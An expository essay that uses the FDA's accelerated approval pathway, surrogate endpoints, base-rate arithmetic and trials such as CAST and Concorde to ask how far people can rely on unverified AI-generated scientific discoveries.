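# What accelerated drug approval teaches about loosening oversight of AI-generated discoveries

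## How accelerated approval works and how it compares with checking AI discoveries

Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease before anyone has shown that the drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer. The company instead shows that the drug changes something quicker to measure, such as tumour size, and must finish proving that it helps patients while it is on sale. The FDA set up the procedure in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. In *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) report 278 such approvals up to 2021. Early HIV drugs reached patients this way, as did imatinib, which transformed the treatment of one kind of leukaemia. Some other drugs went on sale and then failed the later test of whether they helped patients.

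A similar choice now arises over AI-generated discoveries, meaning treatments, materials or policies that an AI system proposed or designed. When candidates arrive faster than anyone can test them, people are tempted to use the promising ones first and test them afterwards. American drug regulators have deliberately done this, and kept records, for more than thirty years.

### Proof before sale

In 1937 an untested liquid medicine for infections, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed over 100 Americans. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. They generally did not have to show that it worked, and they could start selling it if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

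The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* describes how this changed in 1962. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad gave for morning sickness, had caused severe limb defects in thousands of newborns. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it because the company's safety data were insufficient. That October, both houses of Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, in "adequate and well-controlled" clinical studies by qualified experts, and to wait for the FDA's approval.

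Thalidomide is an odd argument for requiring proof of effectiveness, since it was a safety disaster and Kelsey had stopped it under the old law. Better evidence for the requirement came later and got less attention. The 1962 law also ordered a review of the drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on safety alone. Expert panels reviewed about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses, and found only 12 percent of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. The final tally took until the 1980s. According to an FDA poster series for the law's fiftieth anniversary, about one-third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective, although companies had thought them worth selling and doctors had gone on prescribing them.

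### Direct measures and substitutes

Proving a drug's benefit is slow mainly because the benefit takes time to appear. A clinical endpoint, such as stroke, directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. To learn whether a pill prevents strokes, researchers may have to follow thousands of people for years until enough of them have had one.

A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory, imaging or other indirect measure that researchers use in place of the clinical endpoint because they expect it to predict that endpoint. In cancer, the usual surrogate for longer life is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount.

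A validated surrogate is supported by evidence from earlier trials. For example, many trials of different kinds of drugs showed that lowering systolic blood pressure reduces the risk of stroke. As the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* explains, a company can therefore test a new blood pressure drug by measuring blood pressure alone, in a smaller and quicker trial.

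Kaltenboeck and colleagues stress that a valid surrogate has to predict how the clinical endpoint changes after treatment. Correlation between the two is not enough. Patients whose tumours shrink may live longer than the others merely because they were fitter to begin with, in which case a drug that shrinks more tumours might not lengthen anyone's life. Only trials that record both the surrogate and the clinical endpoint can settle whether the surrogate is valid.

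Surrogates are common in drug regulation. By the FDA's count, 45 percent of new drugs approved between 2010 and 2012 were approved on the basis of one. If the surrogate is validated, the drug gets regular approval and the company doesn't have to provide further proof of benefit. Accelerated approval is for drugs whose surrogate has a good rationale but not enough data to validate it.

### AIDS and the 1992 rule

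In 1988, people with AIDS lived an average of three years after diagnosis, while a new drug took about ten years to reach approval. The disease had killed 45,000 Americans, and the only approved treatment, AZT, delayed death but did not prevent it. On 11 October 1988, more than 1,000 demonstrators from ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested nearly 175 of them. According to *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025), a history by Washington's public broadcaster WETA, they wanted a shorter path to approval once a drug was safe and theoretically effective, and an end to trials that gave people with AIDS a placebo. They did not ask the FDA to drop its safety or efficacy requirements. Within a week, the agency issued a rule promising faster approval of drugs for life-threatening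 illnesses.

The HIV drug didanosine, or ddI, became the model for what followed. The FDA approved it in 1991 based on counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. Mark Harrington, one of the activists, describes the evidence in *Access Versus Answers* (1996). After eight weeks, patients who switched from AZT to ddI had gained a few CD4 cells, while those who stayed on AZT kept losing them. A year later, the same trial confirmed that switching helped patients a little.

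In December 1992 the FDA turned this into a general procedure. Under the rule (Federal Register, 1992), the agency may approve a drug for a serious or life-threatening illness based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit, if the drug offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatment. The rule also covers drugs that are safe only under restricted distribution, and drugs with an early clinical effect whose bearing on survival is still unknown. Support for the surrogate can come from patterns of disease in populations, experience with other treatments, or an understanding of how the disease does its damage, but activity in the body alone is not enough. For ddI, the support came largely from AZT studies, which had followed both CD4 counts and patients' health.

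The FDA set no numerical probability for "reasonably likely". It called this "inevitably a matter of judgment" and said it would judge each case individually. Trials still had to be adequate and well-controlled, so on paper the rule relaxed what a trial had to measure but not the standard for running it.

### The bargain, step by step

Velorin is a hypothetical drug for a lung cancer that no longer responds to standard treatment. The company gives it to 100 patients, and the tumours of 30 shrink by the required amount. Such tumours rarely shrink without treatment, so the result is decent evidence that Velorin acts on the cancer. But doctors can infer very little from it about how long the patients will live, especially because this was a single-arm trial, meaning it had no comparison group.

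The company applies for accelerated approval, arguing that a response rate of 30 percent is reasonably likely to mean longer survival. The FDA weighs that argument against the severity of the disease and the drug's side effects, usually with advice from an outside committee. It also checks for a confirmatory trial, which will test whether the expected benefit is real. Under the 1992 rule, this trial was usually supposed to be under way by the time of approval, and a 2022 reform law lets the agency require this.

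Suppose the FDA approves Velorin. The company now has full legal permission to sell it, and doctors can prescribe it. In 1992, the FDA expected insurers to pay for drugs approved this way. The label describes the drug's effect on tumours, not on survival. It also states that continued approval may depend on a confirmatory trial, a standard sentence given on the FDA's *Project Confirm* page on cancer approvals. The company has to send the FDA its advertising at least 30 days before using it.

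Meanwhile, the confirmatory trial randomly assigns 600 patients to Velorin or the best existing treatment and counts deaths. Suppose the results take three years. If the Velorin patients live longer, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one and the special duties end. If they don't, the company can give up the approval or the FDA can withdraw it through an expedited procedure. The FDA may also withdraw it if the company is too slow in carrying out the trial or advertises the drug misleadingly. Each approval covers one use of the drug, called an indication, so Velorin could lose its approval for lung cancer but remain approved for another cancer.

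Everyone who took Velorin in those three years got a drug that regular approval would have kept from them, without knowing whether it worked. If it doesn't work, they had the side effects and may have passed up something better. FDA officials acknowledge this risk. The National Academies' *The Food and Drug Administration's Accelerated Approval Process for New Pharmaceuticals* (2023) quotes Peter Stein of the agency telling a workshop, "We must be comfortable with a failure rate."

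Priority review is separate from accelerated approval, despite the similar name, and a drug can have both. It shortens only the time the FDA spends reviewing an application. The FDA aims to decide within 6 months of receiving the application, compared with 10 for a standard review. The trials take just as long, and the FDA states that the designation does not alter the scientific standard for approval. For Velorin, priority review would save four months of review time, while accelerated approval saves the three years of waiting for survival results.

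### Early doubts

Paul Leber, who ran the FDA's division for drugs of the brain and nervous system, was one of the sharpest critics of the 1992 proposal. The trade newsletter The Pink Sheet reported the comments he filed in *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is "Inconsistent" with FD&C Act*. Leber wrote that the law required evidence that a drug works, and that the proposal replaced that evidence with experts' speculation about unvalidated surrogates. He expected it to lead to large numbers of drugs that had some effect in the body but didn't help patients, and to political pressure against ever removing them. David Kessler, the FDA's commissioner, maintained that the standard had not changed and that the agency had always accepted greater risks for greater possible benefits.

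Paul Meier of the University of Chicago, who supported the rule's aims, asked why the FDA would demand more studies if these drugs had met the usual standard. He wanted to call the procedure "conditional approval". The FDA replied in the Federal Register that the law requires evidence that a drug has the effect its label describes, and that here the label would describe an effect on the surrogate. This answers the legal question, but a patient with lung cancer wants to live longer and doesn't value a smaller tumour for its own sake. The agency conceded that surrogates can mislead, either because the surrogate turns out not to cause the outcome or because the drug does harm that only large, long trials would reveal. It called the fear that surrogates would become the normal route to market "groundless".

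Meier had also warned that withdrawal would be hard if a drug was popular and not obviously toxic. Within two years, some of the activists who had fought for faster access were saying much the same. Another HIV drug, ddC, was the first to go officially through the new procedure. By Harrington's account, its maker, Roche, promised a series of follow-up studies and never carried them out. Roche had much less reason to do them once the drug was on sale. In June 1994 Harrington's organisation, the Treatment Action Group, joined three others in urging the FDA not to invite an early application for Roche's next HIV drug, saquinavir. Harrington is a partisan witness and ddC is a single case, but his complaint is harder to dismiss because his own side had asked for faster access and got it.

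### Cheap candidates and costly checks

Four papers from 2026 describe a version of this problem in science at large. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that a plausible scientific paper used to require expertise, data and a great deal of labour, which kept out much unreliable work before any reviewer saw it. AI has made plausible papers easy to produce without making them comparably easy to check. Ma reasons that reviewing holds up only while the total work of checking papers stays within what the community can supply. If AI multiplied the number of papers by ten and halved the work of checking each one, reviewers would still face five times the load.

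Ma doubts that better AI will fix this by itself. A better generator lets one person produce many more papers with little extra effort, but someone has to check each one separately. People who profit from plausible rubbish can also keep using worse systems.

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, finds the same imbalance at one stage after another. AI-generated ideas lose more of their apparent merit than human ideas do once somebody carries them out. Generated code can run without error but implement the wrong algorithm. Reading well and running cleanly are proxies, quick measures used in place of the outcome that matters. Cancer researchers would recognise the pattern from surrogate endpoints, which are medical proxies.

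*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) addresses the shortage of reviewers by having an automated verifier discard as many invalid candidates as it can while losing few valid ones. Human experts still have to confirm the remaining results, because AI judges cannot reliably establish that a result is right. In *The Socratic PAUSE*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) use the term "verification debt" for the validation still outstanding on results that people have already begun to use, which builds up when nobody checks them. A drug on accelerated approval also has validation outstanding, but the FDA knows which company is responsible for completing it.

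Most of this is reasoning about papers and code, not measurement of drugs or materials, and the gap between producing and checking results is wider in some cases than in others. Celik and Al-Hashimi give an example in which a machine did part of the checking quickly. A proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, arrived in 2026 as some 17 million lines of code for the proof-checking program Lean. Independent researchers compiled it within hours, which confirms that the conclusion follows from the formal statement and its definitions. Mathematicians still have to judge whether that statement and those definitions capture the intended problem, and the researchers expect that understanding the proof may take years.

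No tool like Lean can verify that a drug works. Someone has to give it to patients and wait, just as someone has to make a new material in a laboratory or try a new policy on people. But an AI system can score any number of candidates on a proxy, such as how tightly a molecule should bind to its target or how stable a crystal should be. The imbalance is therefore probably worse here than for the papers Ma has in mind, and the temptation to act on the score and run the test later is probably stronger.

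The 1992 rule was designed for a small number of drugs. The FDA has granted about ten accelerated approvals a year, judging each one individually, and costly development had already weeded out most of the failures before the drugs reached it. AI could weaken that filter and produce too many candidates to judge this way. We therefore need to find out whether accelerated approval gave up validation for speed or mostly just delayed it, and whether the answer applies to candidates that come in far greater numbers, often in fields where no regulator can require a confirmatory trial.

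## Theory: when acting on a proxy does more good than harm

A regulator who approves drugs based on a surrogate endpoint will approve some that help nobody. The number depends partly on the surrogate and partly on which drugs companies submit, and statisticians and economists have modelled both. Their models leave out a great deal, but they are useful for working out when early approval is likely to do more good than harm, and how a large increase in new candidates changes that likelihood.

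### Why a correlated surrogate can mislead

Suppose the best existing treatment for a lung cancer shrinks tumours in 10 of every 100 patients. Those 10 live 24 months on average and the other 90 live 10 months, so the average for all patients is 11.4 months. Velorin, the hypothetical drug from the previous section, shrinks tumours in 30 of every 100. If survival depended only on whether tumours shrank, 30 patients would live 24 months on average, 70 would live 10, and the overall average would rise to 14.2 months.

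But suppose Velorin also damages the heart and shortens every patient's life by four months. Patients whose tumours shrink now live 20 months, the others live 6, and the average is 10.2. Velorin has tripled the response rate but reduced average survival. Within each group, patients whose tumours shrank still outlived the others by 14 months. A researcher who looked only at that comparison would see a strong correlation and might well conclude that tumour shrinkage was an excellent surrogate.

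In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would need to rule this out. Under his definition, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the clinical endpoint. Textbooks usually turn this into four conditions: the treatment changes the surrogate, the treatment changes the clinical endpoint, the surrogate and the clinical endpoint are associated, and, once we know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing their treatment doesn't help us predict the clinical endpoint. The fourth condition can be written as P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is the clinical endpoint, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. Velorin fails this condition because, among patients whose tumours shrank, those on Velorin live 20 months and those on the older treatment live 24.

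The last condition requires the treatment's whole effect to run through the surrogate. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that this is rarely realistic. Most drugs do more than one thing in the body. The condition is also awkward to use, because researchers can check it only once they have a drug's clinical results, and by then they no longer need the surrogate for that drug.

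Researchers now mostly rely on a looser test. They collect randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the clinical endpoint, and treat each trial as one data point, recording how much the treatment changed each measure relative to the comparison group. If treatments that change the surrogate more also reliably help patients more, the surrogate is valid at the trial level. The 14-month gap between Velorin patients is only a patient-level association. In a trial-level analysis, Velorin would show a large gain in response rate but a loss of 1.2 months of life, and a few drugs like it would destroy the apparent relationship between response rate and survival.

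A surrogate can pass this test in one disease and fail it in another. Progression-free survival, the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies, predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute also cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates from trials in chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published a meta-analysis relating treatment effects on the surrogate to effects on patients. Of the other 15, only 3 showed consistently strong associations. In cancer, only one of 15 validation studies by the FDA found a strong correlation between a surrogate and overall survival, according to *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists.

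Some of these surrogates may be better than they look. Without a meta-analysis, nobody knows whether a surrogate is good or bad. In cancer trials, patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug once their tumours grow, which hides part of any survival benefit. But a regulator who has to decide today cannot assume that a surrogate is better than the evidence shows.

Validation is also slow, even when the evidence already exists. Researchers began a project in 2013 to have the FDA accept bone density as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. Companies had already been measuring it in such trials for decades, but the FDA didn't accept it until December 2025. No single company has much reason to pay for this work, because its competitors can use a validated surrogate too. Validating an AI system's score for a new kind of molecule or material starts with less evidence, because there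 are no finished trials of similar candidates to compare the score with.

### Base rates and queues

Even a proxy with known error rates can give good or bad results, depending on which candidates are tested. Suppose a test passes 80 percent of the candidates that work and 20 percent of those that don't. The share of passing candidates that work then depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all tested candidates that work.

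| Candidates | Base rate | Working candidates that pass | Useless candidates that pass | Share of passes that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 160 | 1,960 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 240 | 140 | 63% |

Every row uses the same test. Passing it multiplies the odds that a candidate works by four, because a working candidate is four times as likely to pass as a useless one. Odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, while odds of 1 to 49 become only 4 to 49.

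In the second row, an AI system has produced ten times as many candidates but of lower average quality. Twice as many working candidates get through, which is a fair argument for speed, but so do 1,780 more useless ones, about 22 for each extra one that works. In the third row, AI has made the candidates better without changing their number, and most of those that pass now work. Counting candidates isn't enough to tell which row applies; someone has to follow a sample of them to the end and see how many work.

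Whether to use everything that passes also depends on how much harm each of the two kinds of mistake does. The first row has 180 useless candidates and 80 working ones, so early use does more good than harm only if a working candidate does more than 2.25 times as much good as a useless one does harm. That threshold is 12.25 times in the second row and a little under 0.6 times in the third.

Early approval also creates a queue of approved drugs that have not yet been shown to work. Suppose a regulator grants 20 early approvals a year and each drug takes 3.2 years to confirm or refute. The 3.2 years is an assumption, to be compared with the measured times in the cohort studies discussed later. At any moment, 20 × 3.2 = 64 approved drugs await proof. With ten times the approvals and the same delay, 640 do. If 31 percent of approved drugs work, about 44 of the 64 do not work. If all 640 drugs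 come from the second row of the table, where only 7.5 percent work, about 592 do not work.

The 640 figure is optimistic, because it assumes that ten times as many confirmatory trials can run at once without taking longer. Trials need patients, doctors and money, and AI doesn't increase the number of patients with a rare cancer. If hospitals could still finish only 20 trials a year while the regulator granted 200 approvals, the backlog of approvals awaiting confirmation would grow by 180 every year.

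### Better proxies or more candidates

Drug companies have already been through one large increase in the number of candidate drugs. In the 1980s and 1990s, chemists learned to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year as before, and machines tested them far more cheaply. Yet the cost of research and development per new drug, after inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley (2016) suggest in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that costs rose because companies lost some of their best proxies, even as they worked faster. When a laboratory or animal test predicted human benefit well, researchers used it to find good treatments and then had little reason to keep using it. They moved on to diseases for which they had only poor tests.

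That history is a hypothesis, but the model behind it is simple enough to check. Each candidate has a true merit, which researchers learn only at the end of development, and a score on a proxy. Both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The correlation between them ranges from 0, where the score gives no information about merit, to 1, where it ranks candidates perfectly. Researchers keep only candidates that score above a cut-off. Screening more candidates lets them raise the cut-off and still have some left to develop.

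Suppose 1 percent of candidates are good enough to succeed and the correlation is 0.4. If researchers keep the top one in 10,000, the model implies that about 21 percent of those they keep are good. Screening ten times as many candidates and keeping the top one in 100,000 raises the figure to about 28 percent, and screening a hundred times as many raises it to about 35 percent. Increasing the correlation to 0.5 also raises it to about 35 percent, without screening more candidates.

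Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern over much of the range they examined, with a 0.1 rise in correlation improving results more than a tenfold rise in the number of candidates screened. Screening more candidates barely helped when the correlation was very low, and helped a great deal only when the proxy was already good. Unlike in the table above, more candidates never hurt in this model, because the base rate stays fixed and researchers become choosier as the numbers grow. Neither condition holds for a regulator who keeps the old pass mark while the candidates get worse.

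The model also shows why top scorers disappoint. A very high score usually reflects both real merit and error in the candidate's favour. With normal distributions, a candidate's expected merit is its score times the correlation, with both score and merit measured in standard deviations from the average. At a correlation of 0.4, the top one in 10,000 candidates score about 4.0 on average and have an expected merit of 1.6. The top one in 100,000 score about 4.5 and have an expected merit of 1.8. Picking the top scorers is still right, because expected merit rises with score. But the gap between score and expected merit also widens, from 2.4 to 2.7, so anyone who takes the scores at face value will overestimate the winners by more after a bigger search.

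A second proxy can help if its errors differ from those of the first. In the model, adding a second test that largely repeats the first and has little to do with the final outcome can even lower the share of good candidates among those that pass. Two AI models trained on the same data might well be such a pair. In Lubroth's interview *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell describes the opposite case, a compound that protected nerve cells in macaques, rats, mice and pigs after very different injuries. Each animal was probably an inaccurate model of humans, but for different reasons, so their agreement was stronger evidence. Scannell co-founded the company developing such compounds, so his example illustrates the point but isn't independent evidence that they work.

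Scannell told Lubroth that training AI on results from laboratory tests that predict human disease poorly only produces wrong answers faster. But Scannell thinks the best results come when researchers have a good test and use AI to help run it on many more candidates. AI could also improve the proxy, for example by extracting more from human data, and in this model even a small improvement would help a lot.

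But few people know how good their proxy is. Scannell and Bosley think most drug researchers would regard a difference of 0.1 in correlation as small or unknowable, whereas molecules are easy to count. Their results also depend on good candidates being rare, and some would change if merit and scores don't follow bell curves. The model also assumes that the correlation holds among candidates with the most extreme scores. An AI system that designs candidates to score well may produce ones quite unlike those used to check the proxy, and the correlation could be much weaker for them.

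### What companies choose to submit

So far the base rate has been a fact of nature. In reality companies decide which drugs to test, and an easier test may change their decision. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, treat this as a game between a regulator, who cannot see whether a drug works, and a company, which can. The company pays for a trial and earns a profit if the drug passes. A company with a useless drug will still run the trial if

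chance of a false pass × profit from approval > cost of the trial.

Suppose a trial costs $50 million and an approval is worth $1 billion. If a useless drug has a 5 percent chance of passing, the company's expected revenue is $50 million, which only covers the trial. At 20 percent, the expected revenue is $200 million, and the company comes out $150 million ahead on average. A test that passes 20 percent of useless candidates, like the one in the table above, would therefore attract more of them, and the base rate would fall.

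Bates and colleagues consider a cheaper trial, which costs $10 million and passes 5 percent of useless drugs and 80 percent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, companies with useless drugs don't apply, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, all the companies with useless drugs apply. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs are then useless, even though the trial is the same.

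They also estimate what a company could expect to make by submitting a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming a trial cost of $50 million.

| Rule | Chance that a placebo passes | Profit of $1bn if approved | Profit of $10bn if approved | Profit of $100bn if approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in two trials | 0.06% | −$49m | −$44m | +$13m |
| Success in one stricter trial | 0.5% | −$45m | $0 | +$450m |
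| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1m | +$444m | +$4.9bn |

They call the last rule accelerated, but say it is looser than the FDA's typical behaviour. Their formula also accounts only for drugs that pass by statistical luck. A surrogate creates another way to pass, because a drug can shrink tumours without lengthening anyone's life. Such a drug might pass a well-run trial most of the time. If a company knew its drug was like this, the chance of passing used in the formula should be nearer 80 percent than 5.

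The formula leaves out the cost of discovery because once a company has a useless candidate, what it paid for that candidate doesn't affect whether a trial is worth running. Companies already have what the paper calls a "seemingly infinite supply" of abandoned candidates. Cheaper discovery through AI therefore leaves the condition unchanged but increases the number of candidates it applies to. A cheaper or laxer trial, however, weakens the deterrent. If AI cut the cost of the $50 million trial to $10 million, a useless drug with a 5 percent chance of a $1 billion profit would go from breaking even to an expected gain of $40 million.

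Cheaper trials also bring in more good drugs. A 2015 study cited by the Institute for Progress estimated that each year cut from the wait to reach the market raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent. We can't determine from the formula alone whether good or useless candidates would increase more.

Bates and colleagues propose capping a company's profit at the cost of its trial multiplied by an e-value, a score of the evidence that can be large when a drug works but averages at most 1 when it does not. A company that spends $50 million testing a useless drug would then earn back at most $50 million on average. The company chooses how to score its trial before running it. If the drug could earn at most $1 billion, the company's best choice amounts to an ordinary test with a 5 percent chance of passing a useless drug. If the drug could earn $10 billion, that chance falls to 0.5 percent.

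In a version with several rounds, a company could earn a limited profit on early evidence and stake the rest of its allowance on the next trial. This resembles accelerated approval with a ceiling on early earnings. The FDA does not regulate drug prices or profits, so it sets no such ceiling. But prompt withdrawal would also limit the profit from a useless drug, to perhaps three years' worth instead of ten or more.

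The model assumes that the company knows whether its drug works, which Bates and colleagues concede is seldom true. It also leaves out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers who refuse to pay much for a doubtful drug. The results also depend heavily on the assumed trial cost of $50 million. Bates and colleagues chose a low figure because a company with an ineffective drug would want a small, cheap trial, but they cite another estimate that final-stage trials cost $255 million on average. At that cost, even a company with a 20 percent chance of a $1 billion profit would lose $55 million on average. The economist Aleksey Tetenov had earlier found that a false-pass rate of up to 15 percent would still deter useless submissions for an average drug. The danger is therefore greatest where trials are unusually cheap or profits unusually large. Later work has begun to relax the model's assumptions.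 *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) allows for companies that weigh risk differently, and *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) covers experiments that change as results come in.

### Tolerating more errors for deadlier diseases

A regulator could keep out every useless drug by rejecting all drugs, but patients would then lose the ones that work. The usual one-sided test gives a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing, whether the disease is mild or fatal. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) argues that this chance should depend on the disease.

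Their Bayesian method starts with a probability that the drug works and an estimate of how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, while rejecting an effective one leaves them with the disease. The researchers estimate the harm of leaving patients with the disease from American data on how much death and disability each disease causes. They also account for the people who receive inferior treatment during the trial and the number of patients whom the decision will affect. They then find the trial size and pass mark that minimize the expected harm.

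The optimal chance of a false pass was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, eleven times the usual figure. A patient with a fatal cancer and no good treatment loses much more by missing a drug that works than by taking one that doesn't. The optimal chance was 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 percent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 percent, which is stricter than current practice. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

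This is a strong argument for leniency when patients are dying, and it makes a single error rate for every disease hard to defend. In practice, the fixed rate persists. According to a statistics blog's post on the *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first design approach in the new guidance is still to calibrate a Bayesian trial to its false-positive rate.

However, the model justifies a looser pass mark only if the trial's main measure captures whether the drug works, because it allows for only errors due to chance. Accelerated approval lets trials measure a surrogate instead, such as tumour shrinkage. The model's 27.9 percent tolerance for chance errors doesn't account for how often shrinking a tumour fails to lengthen life. Applying the model to accelerated approval would require an estimate of how often that happens.

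The answer also depends on the base rate. Bates and colleagues take illustrative values from the work of Isakov and colleagues, in which an effective drug for a severe disease does ten times as much good as a useless one does harm. With 1,000 candidates and a 10 percent base rate, using everything that passes the earlier proxy test would do 800 units of good and 180 of harm. With 10,000 candidates and a 2 percent base rate, it would do 1,600 units of good and 1,960 of harm. For a milder disease, an effective drug does only four-sevenths as much good as a useless one does harm, so even at the 30 percent base rate the harm slightly exceeds the good, by 140 units to 137. Leniency can therefore be justified for the candidates that companies submit today but not for a much larger set in which a smaller share work.

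Bates and colleagues object that leniency may itself produce that poorer set. If a trial cost $50 million and a placebo had a 27.9 percent chance of passing, a company could expect to profit from submitting a known placebo whenever approval was worth more than about $179 million. This doesn't refute Isakov and colleagues, who ask how to judge a given drug rather than which drugs the rule will attract. A regulator who wanted to be more lenient in approving drugs for dying patients could limit the damage by capping early profits or withdrawing failed drugs quickly.

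### When accepted results feed the next search

In drug development, a wrong approval mostly harms the people who take the drug. An AI system that learns from its own accepted results can also carry a mistake into its later proposals. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a system that generates candidates, checks them, keeps those that pass and retrains on them.

They identify a "contamination trap", in which valid new results become rarer as the system uses up the easy discoveries, while invalid candidates may stay just as common. A larger share of the accepted results is then wrong, even though the checker is no worse. Suppose the checker accepts 80 percent of valid candidates and 1 percent of invalid ones, and 90 percent of what the system generates is invalid. At first the other 10 percent is all valid and new, and about 10 percent of accepted results are wrong. Later, most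 of the valid output repeats earlier finds, and only 1 percent of all candidates are both valid and new. Of the accepted results that are not repeats, 53 percent are now wrong. When the share of valid new results falls to 0.1 percent, that figure rises to 92 percent.

This is the base-rate problem again, but here the base rate falls because the search is succeeding. If errors are to stay at 10 percent of new acceptances, the checker's false-pass rate has to drop about tenfold each time valid new results become ten times rarer. Better checking usually costs more, so each reliable discovery becomes more expensive as discoveries become scarcer.

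Retraining can make this worse. If the system learns to favour candidates like those it has accepted, it may keep generating the same wrong result and may never produce a valid alternative. Avestimehr and colleagues show that tying each new version of the generator to a fixed original limits how far it can drift. This preserves the search for alternatives but doesn't remove the errors already in the collection.

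They also consider the case where testing is expensive. Suppose a laboratory has $1 million, each candidate costs $1 to generate, and each test costs $1,000. The laboratory can generate and test 999 candidates, or 1,000 if AI makes generation free. It gains almost nothing from cheaper candidates unless they are also better, or AI helps it choose which to test.

In the model, each discovery is separate and either valid or invalid, and the checker's errors are independent. Real checkers may miss the same errors as the systems they check, which would make matters worse. The trap does not arise where a checker lets no invalid results through, as with formal proofs. Avestimehr and colleagues place molecules and materials among the fields where checking is imperfect.

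Drug regulation has a similar but slower loop. The FDA publishes a list of more than 200 surrogates that have supported or could support approvals, but it doesn't state how strong the evidence is for each. Companies use the list as a guide when they design trials, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so a weak surrogate that the agency once accepted can shape later drugs.

In the NOVA model, nothing removes an accepted result, but accelerated approval requires a confirmatory trial and has a procedure for withdrawing approvals. A wrong approval should therefore do harm for only a few years if the company finishes the trial and the FDA acts on the result.

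## Randomised trials that tested the proxies

A randomised trial can test a surrogate directly because chance decides who gets the drug, so the groups should differ only in treatment. Several surrogates backed by good medical reasoning have failed this test, and in one well-known case the drugs killed people.

### Heart-rhythm drugs

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the mid-1980s doctors could suppress the beats with two drugs, encainide and flecainide, and many prescribed them hoping to prevent sudden deaths.

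The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested that hope in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Enrolment began in June 1987, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Patients first tried the drugs without blinding, and researchers then randomised only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone randomised, which should have favoured the drugs.

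In April 1989 the researchers stopped both drugs because too many patients taking them were dying. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months: 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. In the first two weeks of a follow-on trial of a third drug, moricizine, 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

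Doctors would probably not have noticed this in ordinary practice, because a death after a heart attack is not surprising. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting and heart failure, were also about equally common in both groups, so there was no milder harm to alert them.

The result applies most clearly to patients like those in the trial, who had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier. A 2026 review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors have since extended it to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence.

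### HIV: CD4 counts and viral load

In April 1993, four months after the FDA issued its rule, British, Irish and French researchers announced the first results of a trial that cast doubt on CD4 counts, the surrogate the FDA had relied on to approve ddI.

In the trial reported in full in *Concorde* (1994), the Concorde Coordinating Committee tested whether people with HIV should start AZT before they had symptoms. Researchers randomly assigned 877 people to start at once and 872 to take a placebo until they fell ill. From October 1989, doctors could also give AZT to people in the placebo group whose CD4 counts stayed low. After three months, the median CD4 count had risen by 20 cells per microlitre in the immediate group and fallen by 9 in the deferred group. The gap lasted for up to three years, but the higher counts did not bring better outcomes. Three-year survival was 92 percent with immediate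 treatment and 94 percent with deferred treatment, a difference that chance could easily explain, and 18 percent of each group developed AIDS or died.

CD4 counts were still informative, since people with very low counts were more likely to fall ill. But AZT alone raised the count only slightly, and the virus tends to become resistant to it. The committee saw a small early delay in symptoms, which later disappeared. A change in a surrogate can reflect a real effect that is too small or too brief to matter.

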